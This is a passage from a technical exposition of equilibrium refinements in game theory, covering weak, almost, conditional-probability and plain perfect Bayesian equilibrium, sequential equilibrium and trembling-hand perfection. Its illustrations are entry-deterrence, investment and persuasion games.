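from fighting and 1 from accommodating. Fighting is optimal exactly when 3μ − 1 is at least 1, that is, when μ is at least 2/3.

To find the weak PBE, we can take each of the entrant's four strategies, work out the incumbent's belief and best reply, and check whether both types would keep to the strategy.

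| Entrant's strategy | Belief μ after entry | Incumbent's best reply | Would both types keep to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only strong in | 0 | Accommodate | No, the weak type would enter too |
| Only weak in | 1 | Fight | No, the weak type would stay out |
| Both types in | 1/2 | Accommodate | Yes |
| Both types out | Any | Fight if μ ≥ 2/3 | Yes, if the incumbent fights |

The last row shows the equilibrium with the threat. It survives if the incumbent would assign probability of at least 2/3 to the weak type after an unexpected entry. The equilibria in which the incumbent would fight with probability at least 1/2 but less than 1 also survive, but they require a belief of exactly 2/3, because the incumbent randomizes only when it is indifferent. Weak PBE therefore removes none of the Bayes-Nash equilibria of the second version.

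Bayes' rule neither supports the belief nor forbids it. If a strong entrant enters with probability $e_S$ and a weak one with probability $e_W$, the rule gives

$$\mu=\frac{\tfrac12 e_W}{\tfrac12 e_W+\tfrac12 e_S}=\frac{e_W}{e_W+e_S}.$$

When both types stay out, Bayes' rule gives 0/0. If entry had positive probability, a belief of 2/3 or more that the entrant is weak would require weak firms to enter at least twice as often as strong ones. An incumbent that kept its original belief of 1/2 would accommodate.

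Rasmusen objects to this kind of belief in a similar game. There the incumbent gets 50 by sharing the market, 60 by fighting a weak entrant and 0 by fighting a strong one, so it fights only if the probability that the entrant is weak is at least 5/6. Rasmusen uses a belief of 9/10 to support the equilibrium in which nobody enters, and asks why weak firms would enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones. The belief doesn't break Bayes' rule, but nothing justifies it. The modeler, not the incumbent, chooses the belief that makes the threat work, and weak PBE allows any belief after entry because nobody enters in this equilibrium.

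The belief can be about an action instead of a type, and then it can be even stranger. In a game from *ECO2030* (Osborne, 2018), player 1 can stop, which gives both players 2, or choose M or R. If she chooses M or R, player 2 replies without knowing which. Player 1 would like to choose M and get 3, but player 2 plans a reply that would give player 1 only 0 after M and 1 after R, so player 1 stops. This reply is optimal for player 2 if she believes that R has probability at least 1/2. But R never gives player 1 more than 1, and stopping would have given her 2.

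### Beliefs that contradict the strategies

In the second version, the strategy profile implied nothing about which type would enter, so the incumbent's belief at least did not conflict with it. Weak PBE also allows beliefs that do conflict with the strategies. A standard textbook example shows this with an entrant that has no private information. The entrant first decides whether to enter. If it stays out, the payoffs are (0, 2). If it enters, both firms choose at the same moment whether to accommodate or fight, with these payoffs (the entrant's first):

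| Entrant | Incumbent accommodates | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodates | 3, 1 | −2, −1 |
| Fights | 1, −2 | −3, −1 |

After entry, the entrant does better by accommodating, whatever the incumbent does. The incumbent's best reply is to accommodate too, so the subgame has only one Nash equilibrium, with payoffs (3, 1). In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the entrant enters and both firms accommodate.

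Now consider the profile in which the entrant stays out but would accommodate if it entered, and the incumbent would fight. Suppose that after entry the incumbent believes the entrant is fighting. This assessment passes every test for a weak PBE:

1. At the start, the entrant gets 0 by staying out. If it entered, the incumbent would fight, and the entrant would get −2 or −3.
2. After entry, the entrant gets −2 by accommodating and −3 by fighting, so its plan to accommodate is optimal.
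3. The incumbent, certain that the entrant is fighting, gets −1 by fighting and −2 by accommodating, so its plan to fight is optimal.
4. Play never reaches the incumbent's information set, so Bayes' rule on path doesn't restrict the belief there.

If the incumbent thinks the entrant fights with probability λ, it expects 1 − 3λ from accommodating and −1 from fighting, so fighting is optimal whenever λ is at least 2/3. But the profile is not subgame perfect, because the entrant accommodates after entry and the incumbent would gain 2 by accommodating too.

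Therefore, neither concept is stricter than the other. Subgame perfection rules out the threat in this example but allows the one in the first version of the entry game, and weak PBE does the reverse.

The argument for adding beliefs to the equilibrium rested on the assumption that they would describe what the other players had done while following their strategies. Here the entrant's strategy is to accommodate after entry, but the incumbent believes that it fights. Entering already departs from the entrant's strategy, but fighting would be a second departure, and the incumbent has no evidence of it. If the entrant entered with any positive probability ε and then followed its strategy, Bayes' rule would put probability (ε × 0)/ε = 0 on fighting. Weak PBE applies the rule only from the root of the tree, where ε is zero, and so does not use what the strategy still specifies for play after entry.

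Weak PBE allows mistaken beliefs even about a player who has done nothing surprising, so they can't always be defended, as the incumbent's could be, by saying that a firm that has surprised it once might do so again. In Bonanno's game with the safe and risky actions, players 2 and 3 face these choices only if player 1 makes a certain opening move. In one weak PBE, player 1 does not make it, player 2 would choose e, and player 3 would take the risky action, believing that player 2 had chosen d. Because player 2 would choose e, player 3 would get 0 from the risky action and 1 from the safe one. Player 3 would be wrong about player 2 even though only player 1 had deviated.

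The result can depend on the order in which the modeler draws simultaneous moves. In the example with the two firms, the entrant's choice after entry comes first in the tree, so it is a past move for the incumbent, whose belief about it comes from μ. If the modeler instead puts the incumbent's choice first and the entrant chooses without seeing it, the entrant's choice becomes a future move, and the incumbent's expectation about it comes from the entrant's strategy. The incumbent then expects the entrant to accommodate and accommodates too. The threat disappears, although neither firm's information or payoffs have changed.

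Requiring subgame perfection as well as weak PBE would remove the threat from both trees, but it would not help in a game with no proper subgames. Suppose that in the second version of the entry game, chance first draws the entrant's strength and neither firm learns it. In one weak PBE, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would take entry as a sign of weakness and fight, even though the entrant cannot reveal what it does not know. If the entrant entered with any positive probability, Bayes' rule would leave the incumbent's belief at 1/2, and the incumbent would accommodate. Osborne gives a game with the same flaw, in which player 1 settles for a payoff of 1 when 2 is available because of a belief that no strategy of player 1 could produce. Wolitzky calls this "signaling what you don't know" and lists it among the defects that stronger definitions of PBE avoid.

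The flaw also affects applied work on persuasion. In an example of Watson's, a state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and player 1, who does not know it, chooses a test whose result player 2 will see. Player 1 always wants player 2 to act. Acting gives player 2 a payoff of 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0, and not acting gives 0. Player 1's best test is always positive in state 1 and positive half the time in state 0. A positive result then makes state 1 twice as likely as state 0, which is just enough for player 2 to act, so the overall probability of acting is 3/4. There is also a weak PBE in which player 1 chooses a test that reveals the state exactly, and player 2 acts only half the time. Player 1 doesn't switch to the better test because player 2 would read its positive result as proof of state 0. Watson notes that most papers on such problems assume player 1 picks the better test, without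 stating the restriction on beliefs that would rule out the other equilibrium.

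## Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and beliefs after a probability-zero move

Weak PBE accepts these odd beliefs because it applies Bayes' rule only on the equilibrium path. Economists who use perfect Bayesian equilibrium usually want players to apply the rule "whenever possible", including after a move that had probability zero. Theorists have formalized this requirement in at least half a dozen definitions of the equilibrium. All of them require sequential rationality and correct beliefs on the equilibrium path, but they differ on what a player may infer from a probability-zero move.

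### Where Bayes' rule is possible

A game in Bonanno's *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I* (2010) shows why the phrase is ambiguous. Player 1 chooses a, b or c, and c ends the game with payoffs (1, 0, 0). After b, player 2 chooses d or e. Player 3 then chooses f or g, knowing only that player 1 did not choose c. The payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are as follows.

| Earlier moves | Player 3: f | Player 3: g |
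|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| b, then d | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| b, then e | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose player 1 chooses c, player 2 would choose d and player 3 would choose f. Player 1 gets 1 and would get 0 from a or b, so she stays with c. But player 3 would choose f only if she thinks it sufficiently likely that player 2 chose e. She must believe that the probability of "b, then e" is at least the probability of "b, then d" plus twice the probability of a.

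One could argue that player 3 can believe this, because her information set has probability zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't apply and she can believe anything. One could also argue that the rule still partly restricts her beliefs. If player 1 chose b, then player 2's strategy was to choose d, so "b, then e" has conditional probability zero, even though the rule can't determine how likely b is compared with a. Under the second argument, player 3 would choose g, and player 1 would switch to a and get 2.

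The profile is subgame perfect because the game has no proper subgame, and it is part of a weak PBE if player 3 is certain that play went "b, then e".

González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez (2010), in *On the Notion of Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, discuss a similar tree. They prefer the argument that applies the rule to part of the question, but doubt that a definition based on it would be easy to use in every game. They propose a simpler concept, which requires a weak PBE from every information set for which no later information set mixes nodes that follow it with nodes that don't. This guarantees subgame perfection, but it doesn't help in Bonanno's game, because player 3's information set contains two nodes that follow b and one that doesn't.

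The economist George Mailath's almost PBE (2025) does apply Bayes' rule in such cases. Suppose that, given the beliefs at any information set and the players' strategies from there, play would reach a later set with positive probability. The player who moves at the later set must then use Bayes' rule to divide probability among the nodes that come from the earlier one. In Bonanno's game, player 2's strategy leads from b to "b, then d" with certainty, so whatever probability player 3 gives to b must all go to "b, then d", and she chooses g. Every almost PBE is also subgame perfect.

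### Conditional probabilities for impossible events

Almost PBE compares an information set only with those it can lead to. *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Merotto and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that this condition is too weak, using an example based on work by Laura Doval and Jeffrey Ely. If player A or player B deviates from the equilibrium, player C sees who did it and then, in effect, tosses a fair coin. Player D sees how the coin lands but not who deviated. Almost PBE allows D to blame A after heads and B after tails, even though the coin is fair whoever deviated. Each of C's nodes leads to only one node in each of D's information sets, so almost PBE does not restrict how D divides probability between A and B.

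D's two beliefs could not come from a single opinion about who was more likely to deviate. Merotto and Wolitzky exclude such combinations by deriving every belief from one conditional probability system. An ordinary probability distribution determines conditional probabilities only for events that have positive probability. A conditional probability system specifies $P(A\mid B)$ for every event $A$ and every non-empty event $B$, even if $B$ had probability zero at the start. For each $B$, these numbers behave like ordinary probabilities that add up to 1 within $B$. They must also satisfy the chain rule,

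$$P(A\mid C)=P(A\mid B)\,P(B\mid C)\qquad\text{whenever } A\subseteq B\subseteq C.$$

If $P(B\mid C)$ is positive, we can divide the chain rule by it to get Bayes' rule. If it is zero, both sides of the chain rule are zero and $P(A\mid B)$ can take any value. A player can therefore form a new belief after a surprise, but must use Bayes' rule from then on. In the coin example, D can start with any opinion about who deviated, but the chain rule gives the same opinion after heads as after tails.

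A conditional probability PBE is a sequentially rational assessment whose beliefs come from a conditional probability system defined over the possible ends of the game. The system must also give future moves the probabilities that the strategies specify, starting from any node to which the player moving there assigns positive probability. Doval and Ely had proposed a version whose system is defined over strategy profiles, and Merotto and Wolitzky prove that the two versions are equivalent.

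Writing out a whole system would be tedious. A game with only eight possible ends has 256 events and 65,280 pairs of an event and a non-empty condition. Merotto and Wolitzky show that two numbers for each node are enough. Node $x$ gets a rank $r_x$, which is a whole number starting from 0, and a probability $p_x$ greater than 0 and at most 1. Within an information set $h$, only the nodes with the lowest rank count:

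$$\mu(x\mid h)=\frac{p_x}{\sum_{y\in h,\;r_y=r_{\min}(h)}p_y}\quad\text{if } r_x=r_{\min}(h),\qquad \mu(x\mid h)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

We can think of the ranks as numbering a list of theories about how people play. Theory 0 is the equilibrium. When a player sees something her current theory rules out, she moves to the next theory on the list that allows it. The rank of a node is the number of the first theory under which play can reach it, and $p_x$ is its probability under that theory.

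The root has rank 0 and probability 1, and the other numbers must obey three rules:

1. From a node to which the player there gives positive probability, an action that her strategy uses keeps the rank, and $p$ is multiplied by the probability of the action.
2. From such a node, an action that her strategy never uses leads to a higher rank, and the new $p$ is free.
3. From a node to which the player gives probability zero, the rank must not fall, but there is no other restriction.

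We can test the formula on the previous section's example, in which the firms choose simultaneously after entry. The entrant stays out but would accommodate if it entered, and the incumbent would fight because it believes the entrant is fighting. Staying out has rank 0. Entry has probability zero under the entrant's strategy, so we can give it rank 1 and $p$ = 1. After entry, the entrant accommodates for certain, so "enters and accommodates" also has rank 1 and $p$ = 1, while "enters and fights" has rank 2 or higher. The incumbent's two nodes therefore have different ranks, and the formula gives the accommodating entrant probability 1/1 = 1. With that belief, the incumbent prefers to accommodate, so it would not carry out its threat to fight.

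Bonanno's definition of PBE is older and also uses a ranking, which orders all nodes by plausibility. A node is never more plausible than the nodes before it. At each information set, at least one action preserves plausibility, and the same actions must do so at every node in the set. Chance moves always preserve it. A player's strategy gives positive probability to exactly the actions that preserve plausibility, and her beliefs give positive probability to exactly the most plausible nodes in her information set. Bayes' rule applies to the probabilities of equally plausible nodes. In the game with actions a to g, "b, then d" is as plausible as b, and "b, then e" is less plausible, so player 3 can't believe that e happened. Bonanno derives these conditions from a theory in logic about how a rational person revises beliefs when new information contradicts them.

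### Whether one firm's deviation is evidence about another

Merotto and Wolitzky also consider a game with three firms. A firm that doesn't invest gets 0. A firm that invests gets the number of investing firms minus 3/2, which is 3/2 if all three firms invest, 1/2 if two do and −1/2 if only one does. Firms A and B choose at the same time, and then firm C sees B's choice but not A's.

If B invests, C gets at least 1/2 by investing too, whatever A did. B can rely on this, so it invests, and so A invests as well. All three firms therefore invest on path in every sequentially rational assessment. If C saw that B had not invested, C would get 1/2 from investing if A had invested and −1/2 if A had not. C would therefore invest only if it believed the probability that A had invested was at least 1/2.

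Suppose A and B each fail to invest by mistake with a small probability, independently of each other. Then the probability that A did not invest, given that B did not, is the probability that A made a mistake. This goes to zero as mistakes become rarer, so C should still believe that A invested, and should invest too.

Conditional probability PBE allows C to conclude the opposite. The node where only B stayed out and the node where both A and B stayed out can both have rank 1, with $p$ = 1/4 at the first and $p$ = 3/4 at the second. B gives probability zero to A having stayed out, so the only rule that applies to the second deviation is that ranks must not fall, and the deviation needn't raise the rank. By the formula, C then assigns probability 3/4 to both firms having stayed out and doesn't invest. Merotto and Wolitzky suggest that C might suspect a shock to the market where A and B both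 operate.

In this game the belief changes only C's plan after a deviation, because B prefers to invest either way. With slightly different payoffs, the belief would also affect the outcome. Suppose B got 2 by staying out whenever C invested, and still got 0 by staying out otherwise. If C went on trusting A after a deviation by B, B would gain by staying out, since 2 is more than 3/2, and investment by all three firms would not be an equilibrium. If C took B staying out as a sign that A had stayed out too, C would not invest. B would then get 0 by staying out, so it would invest.

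### No signalling what you don't know

The best-known definition of PBE doesn't let C make this inference. Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*, defined it for multi-stage games with observed actions and independent types. In such games chance draws each player's type separately, the players choose simultaneously at each stage, and everyone sees the actions before the next stage begins. Watson summarizes the restrictions on beliefs:

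1. From one stage to the next, beliefs about a player's type change only in response to that player's own action.
2. These changes follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies, even if an earlier surprise has already taken play off the path.
3. Beliefs treat different players' types as independent.

Suppose an unexpected entry in the entry game has led the incumbent to believe that the entrant is weak with probability 2/3. The entrant then decides whether to advertise, which a strong entrant always does and a weak one does half the time. After seeing an advertisement, the incumbent must believe the entrant is weak with probability

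$$\frac{\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot1}=\frac12 .$$

The incumbent was free to choose its belief about the entrant's strength after entry, but not after the advertisement. The actions of a second incumbent that knew nothing about the entrant's strength could not affect this belief either.

Fudenberg and Tirole extended the idea to other games in a condition they called general reasonableness, which also uses a conditional probability system. Suppose a player can't tell node $x$ from node $y$ and takes action $a$. If $xa$ and $ya$ are the nodes that follow, then

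$$P(xa\mid xa\text{ or }ya)=P(x\mid x\text{ or }y).$$

The player couldn't tell whether the true node was $x$ or $y$ when choosing $a$, so the action can't change the relative probabilities of the two nodes. In the investment game, B doesn't know whether A has invested, so B's failure to invest is no evidence that A failed to invest. C must therefore continue to believe that A invested.

General reasonableness also rules out the incumbent's threat in the variant of the entry game where neither firm knows the entrant's strength. Weak PBE allowed the incumbent to take entry as a sign of weakness, but under general reasonableness the probability of a weak entrant stays at 1/2 after entry, so the incumbent accommodates. Almost PBE and conditional probability PBE both allow the threat, because they let the incumbent form any belief immediately after an entry that had probability zero. Wolitzky's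 earlier lecture notes listed this kind of signalling as a defect, but conditional probability PBE permits it by design.

Bonanno's PBE is also permissive here. In an example from *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part II* (Bonanno 2014), everyone expects player 1 to end the game. If she doesn't, player 2 learns only that she chose a or b, and is certain that it was a. Player 2 then makes an unexpected move, and player 3, who also can't tell a from b, is certain that it was b. Player 2's move has reversed the shared belief about player 1's choice, even though player 2 knew nothing that could justify the reversal. *Exploring the Gap between Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium* (2016) calls a revision "conservative" if it avoids such reversals. The paper adds the requirement that if one node is at least as plausible as another in the same information set,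 this remains true after the same action at both. This requirement rules out the reversal, and with it C must trust A in the investment game.

### Learning about a state the sender never saw

Watson's persuasion example from the previous section is an example of information design. In its odd weak PBE, the sender chooses a fully revealing test because the receiver would take a positive result on the better test, which is positive half the time in state 0, as proof of state 0.

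Watson's plain consistency excludes this belief. It concerns a player who moves from one of her information sets to the next and learns something about two separate parts of play, such as the sender's choice and the chance moves. If she previously considered the parts independent, and has learned one fact about each, she must update her belief about each part separately. In symbols, if her earlier belief about part $L$ was $p_L$ and she has learned that $L$ lies in the set $E_L$, her new belief must be

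$$p'_L(X)=p_L(X\mid E_L)\qquad\text{whenever } p_L(E_L)>0,$$

even if what she learned about the other part had probability zero. Watson's general definition also covers cases where the information is not a simple pair of facts.

In the example, the sender's choice of test surprises the receiver, but a positive result from that test does not. She must therefore keep the original probabilities for the state when she interprets the result. A positive result then makes state 1 twice as likely as state 0, which leaves her indifferent between acting and not acting. The sender can make her strictly prefer to act by choosing a test that is positive 40% of the time in state 0. After a positive result from this test, state 1 has probability 5/7, and acting gives the receiver 5/7 − 2 × 2/7 = 1/7 on average. She acts with probability 0.7, compared with 0.5 under the fully revealing test, so the sender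 has reason to abandon the revealing test.

More generally, Watson proves that in games of this kind the receiver must explain a surprise by supposing the sender deviated and chance did not. The deviation can reveal only information the sender had. For example, if the sender had a private hint about the state, the receiver could take the choice of test as evidence about that hint.

Conditional probability PBE, almost PBE and Bonanno's PBE all still allow the receiver to infer state 0. With ranked probabilities, we can give rank 1 to the node where the state is 0 and the sender chooses the better test, and rank 2 to the corresponding node for state 1. The same freedom lets C distrust A.

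Redrawing the tree can exclude the odd belief in this game, but not in every game. If chance draws the test result first and the state only after the receiver has acted, the state is a future chance move with known probabilities, and weak PBE already excludes the odd belief. But Watson describes a game with two senders and two receivers for which no redrawing works. Player 1 tries to persuade player 3 about one state, player 2 tries to persuade player 4 about another, and each sender knows the state that the other sender's test concerns. To redraw the tree this way for both pairs, chance would have to draw the first state after player 3 moves but before player 2 does, and the second state after player 4 moves but before player 1 does. Since each sender moves before their receiver, this order is circular.

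Watson looked at ten articles with models of this kind that appeared in five leading economics journals in 2022 and 2023. One did not formally define its version of PBE, and seven did not report an analysis of the complete game. Watson says that one of his own articles, from 1996, did not report one either.

### Strategic independence

General reasonableness still allows some deviations to be correlated. Merotto and Wolitzky show this by changing the investment game. B can now stay out, invest a little or invest a lot, and in equilibrium A and B both stay out. C sees A's choice and whether B has invested, but not how much. If B invests unexpectedly, C may believe that the investment is small if A stayed out and large if A invested, even though B didn't know A's choice. General reasonableness allows this because C knows A's choice. It excludes only beliefs that correlate a deviation with information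 that neither the deviator nor the observer has.

Battigalli (1996), in *Strategic Independence and Perfect Bayesian Equilibria*, excludes this belief too. Divide the players into two groups, $J$ and $K$. Strategic independence means that information about how group $K$ plays doesn't affect beliefs about how group $J$ plays:

$$P(A_J\mid B_J\text{ and }C_K)=P(A_J\mid B_J\text{ and }D_K),$$

where $A_J$ and $B_J$ are any events about $J$'s strategies, and $C_K$ and $D_K$ any events about $K$'s. For ordinary probabilities, this is the usual definition of independence when the conditions have positive probability. Battigalli requires it for conditions with probability zero as well. C's belief about the size of B's investment must then be the same whatever A did.

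Battigalli also shows that the beliefs general reasonableness allows can depend on how the modeler draws simultaneous moves. In the changed investment game, if the tree shows A moving first, the condition compares nodes that differ in A's choice, so it doesn't restrict the probabilities of a small and a large investment. If the tree shows B moving first, A can't tell "small" from "large", and A's action must leave their relative probability unchanged. C therefore can't link the size of B's investment to what A did. The two trees describe the same situation, and strategic independence gives the same answer in both.

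Strategic independence is close to Kreps and Wilson's consistency condition for sequential equilibrium. That condition derives beliefs from small independent mistakes. Battigalli proves that the two conditions are equivalent in games with observable deviators, where a player off the equilibrium path can always identify who left it. In other games, Kreps and Wilson's condition is stricter. Watson reports that applied economists have not adopted strategic independence because it is hard to verify in complicated games.

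### Which concepts are stricter

Merotto and Wolitzky order most of these concepts from strictest to weakest: sequential equilibrium, PBE with strategic independence, PBE with no signalling what you don't know, conditional probability PBE, almost PBE and weak PBE. Every equilibrium under one concept is also an equilibrium under each later one, and some games have additional equilibria under the later one. Bonanno's PBE lies between sequential equilibrium and subgame perfection. Every finite game has a sequential equilibrium, and therefore has an equilibrium under each of these concepts.

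Watson's plain PBE lies between strategic independence and subgame perfection in strength, but neither plain PBE nor conditional probability PBE implies the other. Watson gives an example in which plain PBE is stricter. Everyone expects player 1 to choose a, and player 2 moves without seeing whether she did. Player 2 chooses c, d and e with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Player 3 moves only if player 1 chose b and player 2 chose d or e, and can't tell d from e. Plain consistency requires player 3 to give d probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 1/4, because player 1's deviation reveals nothing about player 2's choice. Under conditional probability PBE, player 3 can give d any probability, because player 2 was certain that player 1 had chosen a and so the strategies don't restrict the conditional probability system after b.

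Plain PBE can also be weaker, because it compares only consecutive information sets of the same player. In the coin example, D has no information set between the start of the game and seeing the coin land, so D can blame A after heads and B after tails without violating plain consistency. Merotto and Wolitzky use a similar example to show that some plain PBE are not conditional probability PBE.

The table shows whether each concept allows three kinds of belief. The first is C taking B's deviation in the investment game as a sign that A also deviated. The second is treating the choice of test in the information-design example as a signal of a state that the sender never saw. The third is D's belief about who deviated depending on a fair coin toss.

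| Concept | B's deviation as evidence about A | Test as evidence of an unseen state | Opinion depends on the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | No | No | No |
| PBE with strategic independence | No | No | No |
| PBE with no signalling what you don't know | No | No | No |
| Plain PBE | No | No | Yes |
| Bonanno's PBE | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditional probability PBE | Yes | Yes | No |
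| Almost PBE | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak PBE | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In multi-stage games with observed actions, almost PBE and conditional probability PBE coincide. They can differ only when players have more complicated information, as D does.

### Arguments about independent deviations

The case for independence starts from Nash equilibrium, which already assumes that players choose their strategies independently. If A and B choose separately, B's choice is not evidence about A's under the rules of the investment game. A modeler who thinks that a shock could affect both firms can add it to the tree as a chance move. Suppose such a shock keeps both firms out three times in a thousand, while B alone stays out by mistake once in a thousand. When B doesn't invest, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 3/4 that A has stayed out too. C's suspicion would then follow from stated assumptions, without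 a special rule about surprises.

Merotto and Wolitzky reply that players may suspect communication or shocks that the model leaves out. No model lists everything that could happen, and a move that should have been impossible is a good reason to doubt the model. Battigalli partly agrees. Kreps and Garey Ramey had argued that a player who finds herself off the path may reasonably expect her opponents' moves to be correlated, and Battigalli calls their case "quite convincing". He defends strategic independence as a useful benchmark but doesn't claim that beliefs should always satisfy it.

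However, conditional probability PBE applies the argument about hidden shocks only to past moves. C may believe that a shock has already affected A and B, but everyone must still expect all players to follow their equilibrium strategies from then on. This makes no difference in the investment game, where C moves last. But if A had a later decision, it would be odd for C to think that a shock had just kept A out and yet be sure that it would not affect that decision. In 1988, Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine studied equilibria that also allow shocks to affect future play. Merotto and Wolitzky note that the resulting concept is very permissive and does not even imply subgame perfection. Their own concept keeps backward induction by treating past and future play differently, which the argument about shocks doesn't justify.

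The two main examples also seem to call for different answers. A common cause could plausibly keep two firms in the same market from investing, but it is much harder to imagine why a sender who doesn't know the state would choose a particular test only when the state is 0. If the receiver suspected that the sender had secret information, the modeler could give the sender that information in the model. Conditional probability PBE allows both links because it treats chance as another player, while general reasonableness forbids both.

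Plain consistency can separate them, because Watson lets the modeler decide where to impose it. The modeler could require receivers to treat chance moves as independent of a sender's deviation, but allow C to suspect a link between A and B. This fits the examples better than a uniform rule does. But "perfect Bayesian equilibrium" then no longer names one concept, and modelers have to state and defend their restrictions in each application.

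### Staying out in the second version of the entry game

Like weak PBE, all the stricter concepts remove the threat in the first version of the entry game. In the second version, the threat is credible only if the incumbent believes that an entrant is weak with probability at least 2/3, and none of the definitions rules out this belief when both types plan to stay out.

The rule against signalling what you don't know has no effect here, because the entrant knows its own strength. A strong entrant and a weak one decide at separate information sets, so the rule doesn't restrict how likely one is to enter relative to the other. With ranked probabilities, we can give "strong enters" rank 1 and $p$ = 1/4 and "weak enters" rank 1 and $p$ = 3/4. The incumbent then believes the entrant is weak with probability 3/4, and fights.

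Independence doesn't help either. Suppose a strong entrant enters by mistake with probability ε and a weak one with probability 3ε, and neither mistake depends on anything else. Since chance makes the two types equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$\mu=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot3\varepsilon}{\tfrac12\cdot3\varepsilon+\tfrac12\cdot\varepsilon}=\frac34$$

for every positive ε, however small. The belief therefore meets even Kreps and Wilson's condition, and because sequential equilibrium is the strictest concept in the table, every other concept accepts the threat too.

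Because the entrant knows its strength, its two types can have different probabilities of entering by mistake, and these definitions don't limit the ratio between those probabilities. The restrictions on beliefs depend on the strategies and on who knows what, but not on the payoffs, so they are the same whether or not a weak firm has more reason to enter than a strong one.

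## Sequential and trembling-hand perfect equilibrium

Bayes' rule gives no belief after an entry that had probability zero. Reinhard Selten avoided this problem in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* by giving every move a positive probability. In his model, players' hands sometimes tremble, so they take each action they didn't intend with a small probability. Play can then reach every information set, Bayes' rule gives a belief at each one, and an empty threat lowers the expected payoff of the player who makes it. Selten proposed finding the equilibria of the game with trembles and then letting the probability of a tremble shrink to zero.

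### Perfect equilibrium

A perturbation η gives each action $c$ a minimum probability $\eta(c)>0$, and the minimums at each information set add up to less than 1. In the perturbed game $\Gamma(\eta)$, players can only use strategies that respect these minimums. A strategy profile σ is a perfect equilibrium, also known as a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, if there is a sequence of perturbations $\eta^k$ and profiles $\sigma^k$ such that

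$$\sigma^k\text{ is a Nash equilibrium of }\Gamma(\eta^k),\qquad \eta^k\to0,\qquad \sigma^k\to\sigma .$$

In the first version of the entry game, the incumbent always does better by accommodating than by fighting. Entry has positive probability in every perturbed game, so the incumbent fights only as often as the perturbation requires. In the limit, it accommodates and both types of entrant enter.

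In the second version, the result depends on the trembles. Suppose a strong entrant must enter with probability at least ε and a weak one with probability at least 3ε, while the incumbent must take each of its actions with probability at least δ. Let both types enter as rarely as they can, and let the incumbent fight with probability 1 − δ. With trembles in this ratio, the incumbent again believes with probability 3/4 that an entrant is weak, so it prefers to fight. Entering would give a strong entrant −1 + 2δ and a weak one −2 + 3δ, and both are negative when δ is small. No player gains by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the perturbed game. As ε and δ go to zero, it converges to "both types stay out, the incumbent would fight", which is therefore a perfect equilibrium.

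Fighting is optimal for the incumbent only if the weak type trembles at least twice as often as the strong one. But Selten's definition requires only one suitable sequence of trembles, which the modeler may choose, so the equilibrium in which the incumbent threatens to fight is perfect. If the ratio is exactly two, the incumbent is indifferent, so the equilibria in which it would fight with a probability between 1/2 and 1 are also perfect.

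Every finite game has a perfect equilibrium. The proof that finite games have Nash equilibria also works for perturbed games, because the allowed strategies still form a closed, bounded and convex set. If we take one equilibrium from each game in a sequence whose perturbations shrink to zero, some subsequence of these equilibria converges, and its limit is perfect.

### Sequential equilibrium

Kreps and Wilson also used trembles, but only to restrict beliefs. An assessment (σ, μ) is consistent if there are strategy profiles $\sigma^k$ that converge to σ and give every action positive probability, such that

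$$\mu(x)=\lim_{k\to\infty}\frac{P^k(x)}{P^k(h)}$$

for every node $x$ in every information set $h$, where $P^k$ is the probability of reaching a node or set under $\sigma^k$. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both consistent and sequentially rational.

In a perfect equilibrium, the strategies must be optimal against the trembles at every step of the sequence, while in a sequential equilibrium they need to be optimal only in the limit. This makes sequential equilibrium "vastly easier to verify", as Kreps and Wilson put it (quoted in Dilmé (2022), *Lexicographic Numbers in Extensive Form Games*). For example, the belief of 3/4 is enough to show that the threat in the second version is sequential, without solving a perturbed game.

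Every perfect equilibrium is part of a sequential equilibrium. The profiles $\sigma^k$ from the definition of perfection imply beliefs that converge along some subsequence. Any action that σ uses is optimal along this subsequence, and it remains optimal in the limit because expected payoffs vary continuously. So every finite game also has a sequential equilibrium.

Sequential equilibria are also subgame perfect. Suppose a subgame starts at node $x$, and let $h$ be an information set inside it. Every node $y$ in $h$ comes after $x$, so under $\sigma^k$ the belief at $y$ is

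$$\frac{P^k(y)}{P^k(h)}=\frac{P^k(x)\,P^k(y\mid x)}{P^k(x)\,P^k(h\mid x)}=\frac{P^k(y\mid x)}{P^k(h\mid x)} .$$

The probability of reaching the subgame cancels, however small it is. In the limit, beliefs inside the subgame therefore obey Bayes' rule at every information set that σ would reach from $x$, so the assessment is a weak PBE of the subgame. The strategies in a weak PBE always form a Nash equilibrium. This holds in every subgame, so σ is subgame perfect.

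### When the two concepts differ

Suppose everyone knows the entrant is strong, and its payoff from staying out is 1 instead of 0. Its payoff from entering is also 1 if the incumbent accommodates. "Enter, accommodate" is a sequential equilibrium, since the entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out. It isn't trembling-hand perfect, because if the incumbent fights by mistake with probability δ, the expected payoff from entering is only 1 − 2δ and the entrant prefers to stay out.

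Kreps and Wilson showed that we get sequential equilibria if we perturb the payoffs as well as the strategies. In this example, raising the entrant's payoff from entering by 3δ makes entering worth 1 + δ. The extra payoff vanishes with the tremble, so "enter, accommodate" is a limit of equilibria of slightly different games.

The example depends on an exact tie. If the payoff from staying out were 0.99, entering would be optimal for small enough trembles and the profile would be perfect. If it were 1.01, entering wouldn't be an equilibrium at all. *The Algebraic Geometry of Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* (Blume and Zame, 1994) proves that perfect and sequential equilibrium have the same strategy profiles for almost all payoffs. For any fixed game tree, the assignments of payoffs to players at the tree's endpoints for which the two concepts differ form a set of lower dimension than the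 set of all such assignments, like a line in a plane.

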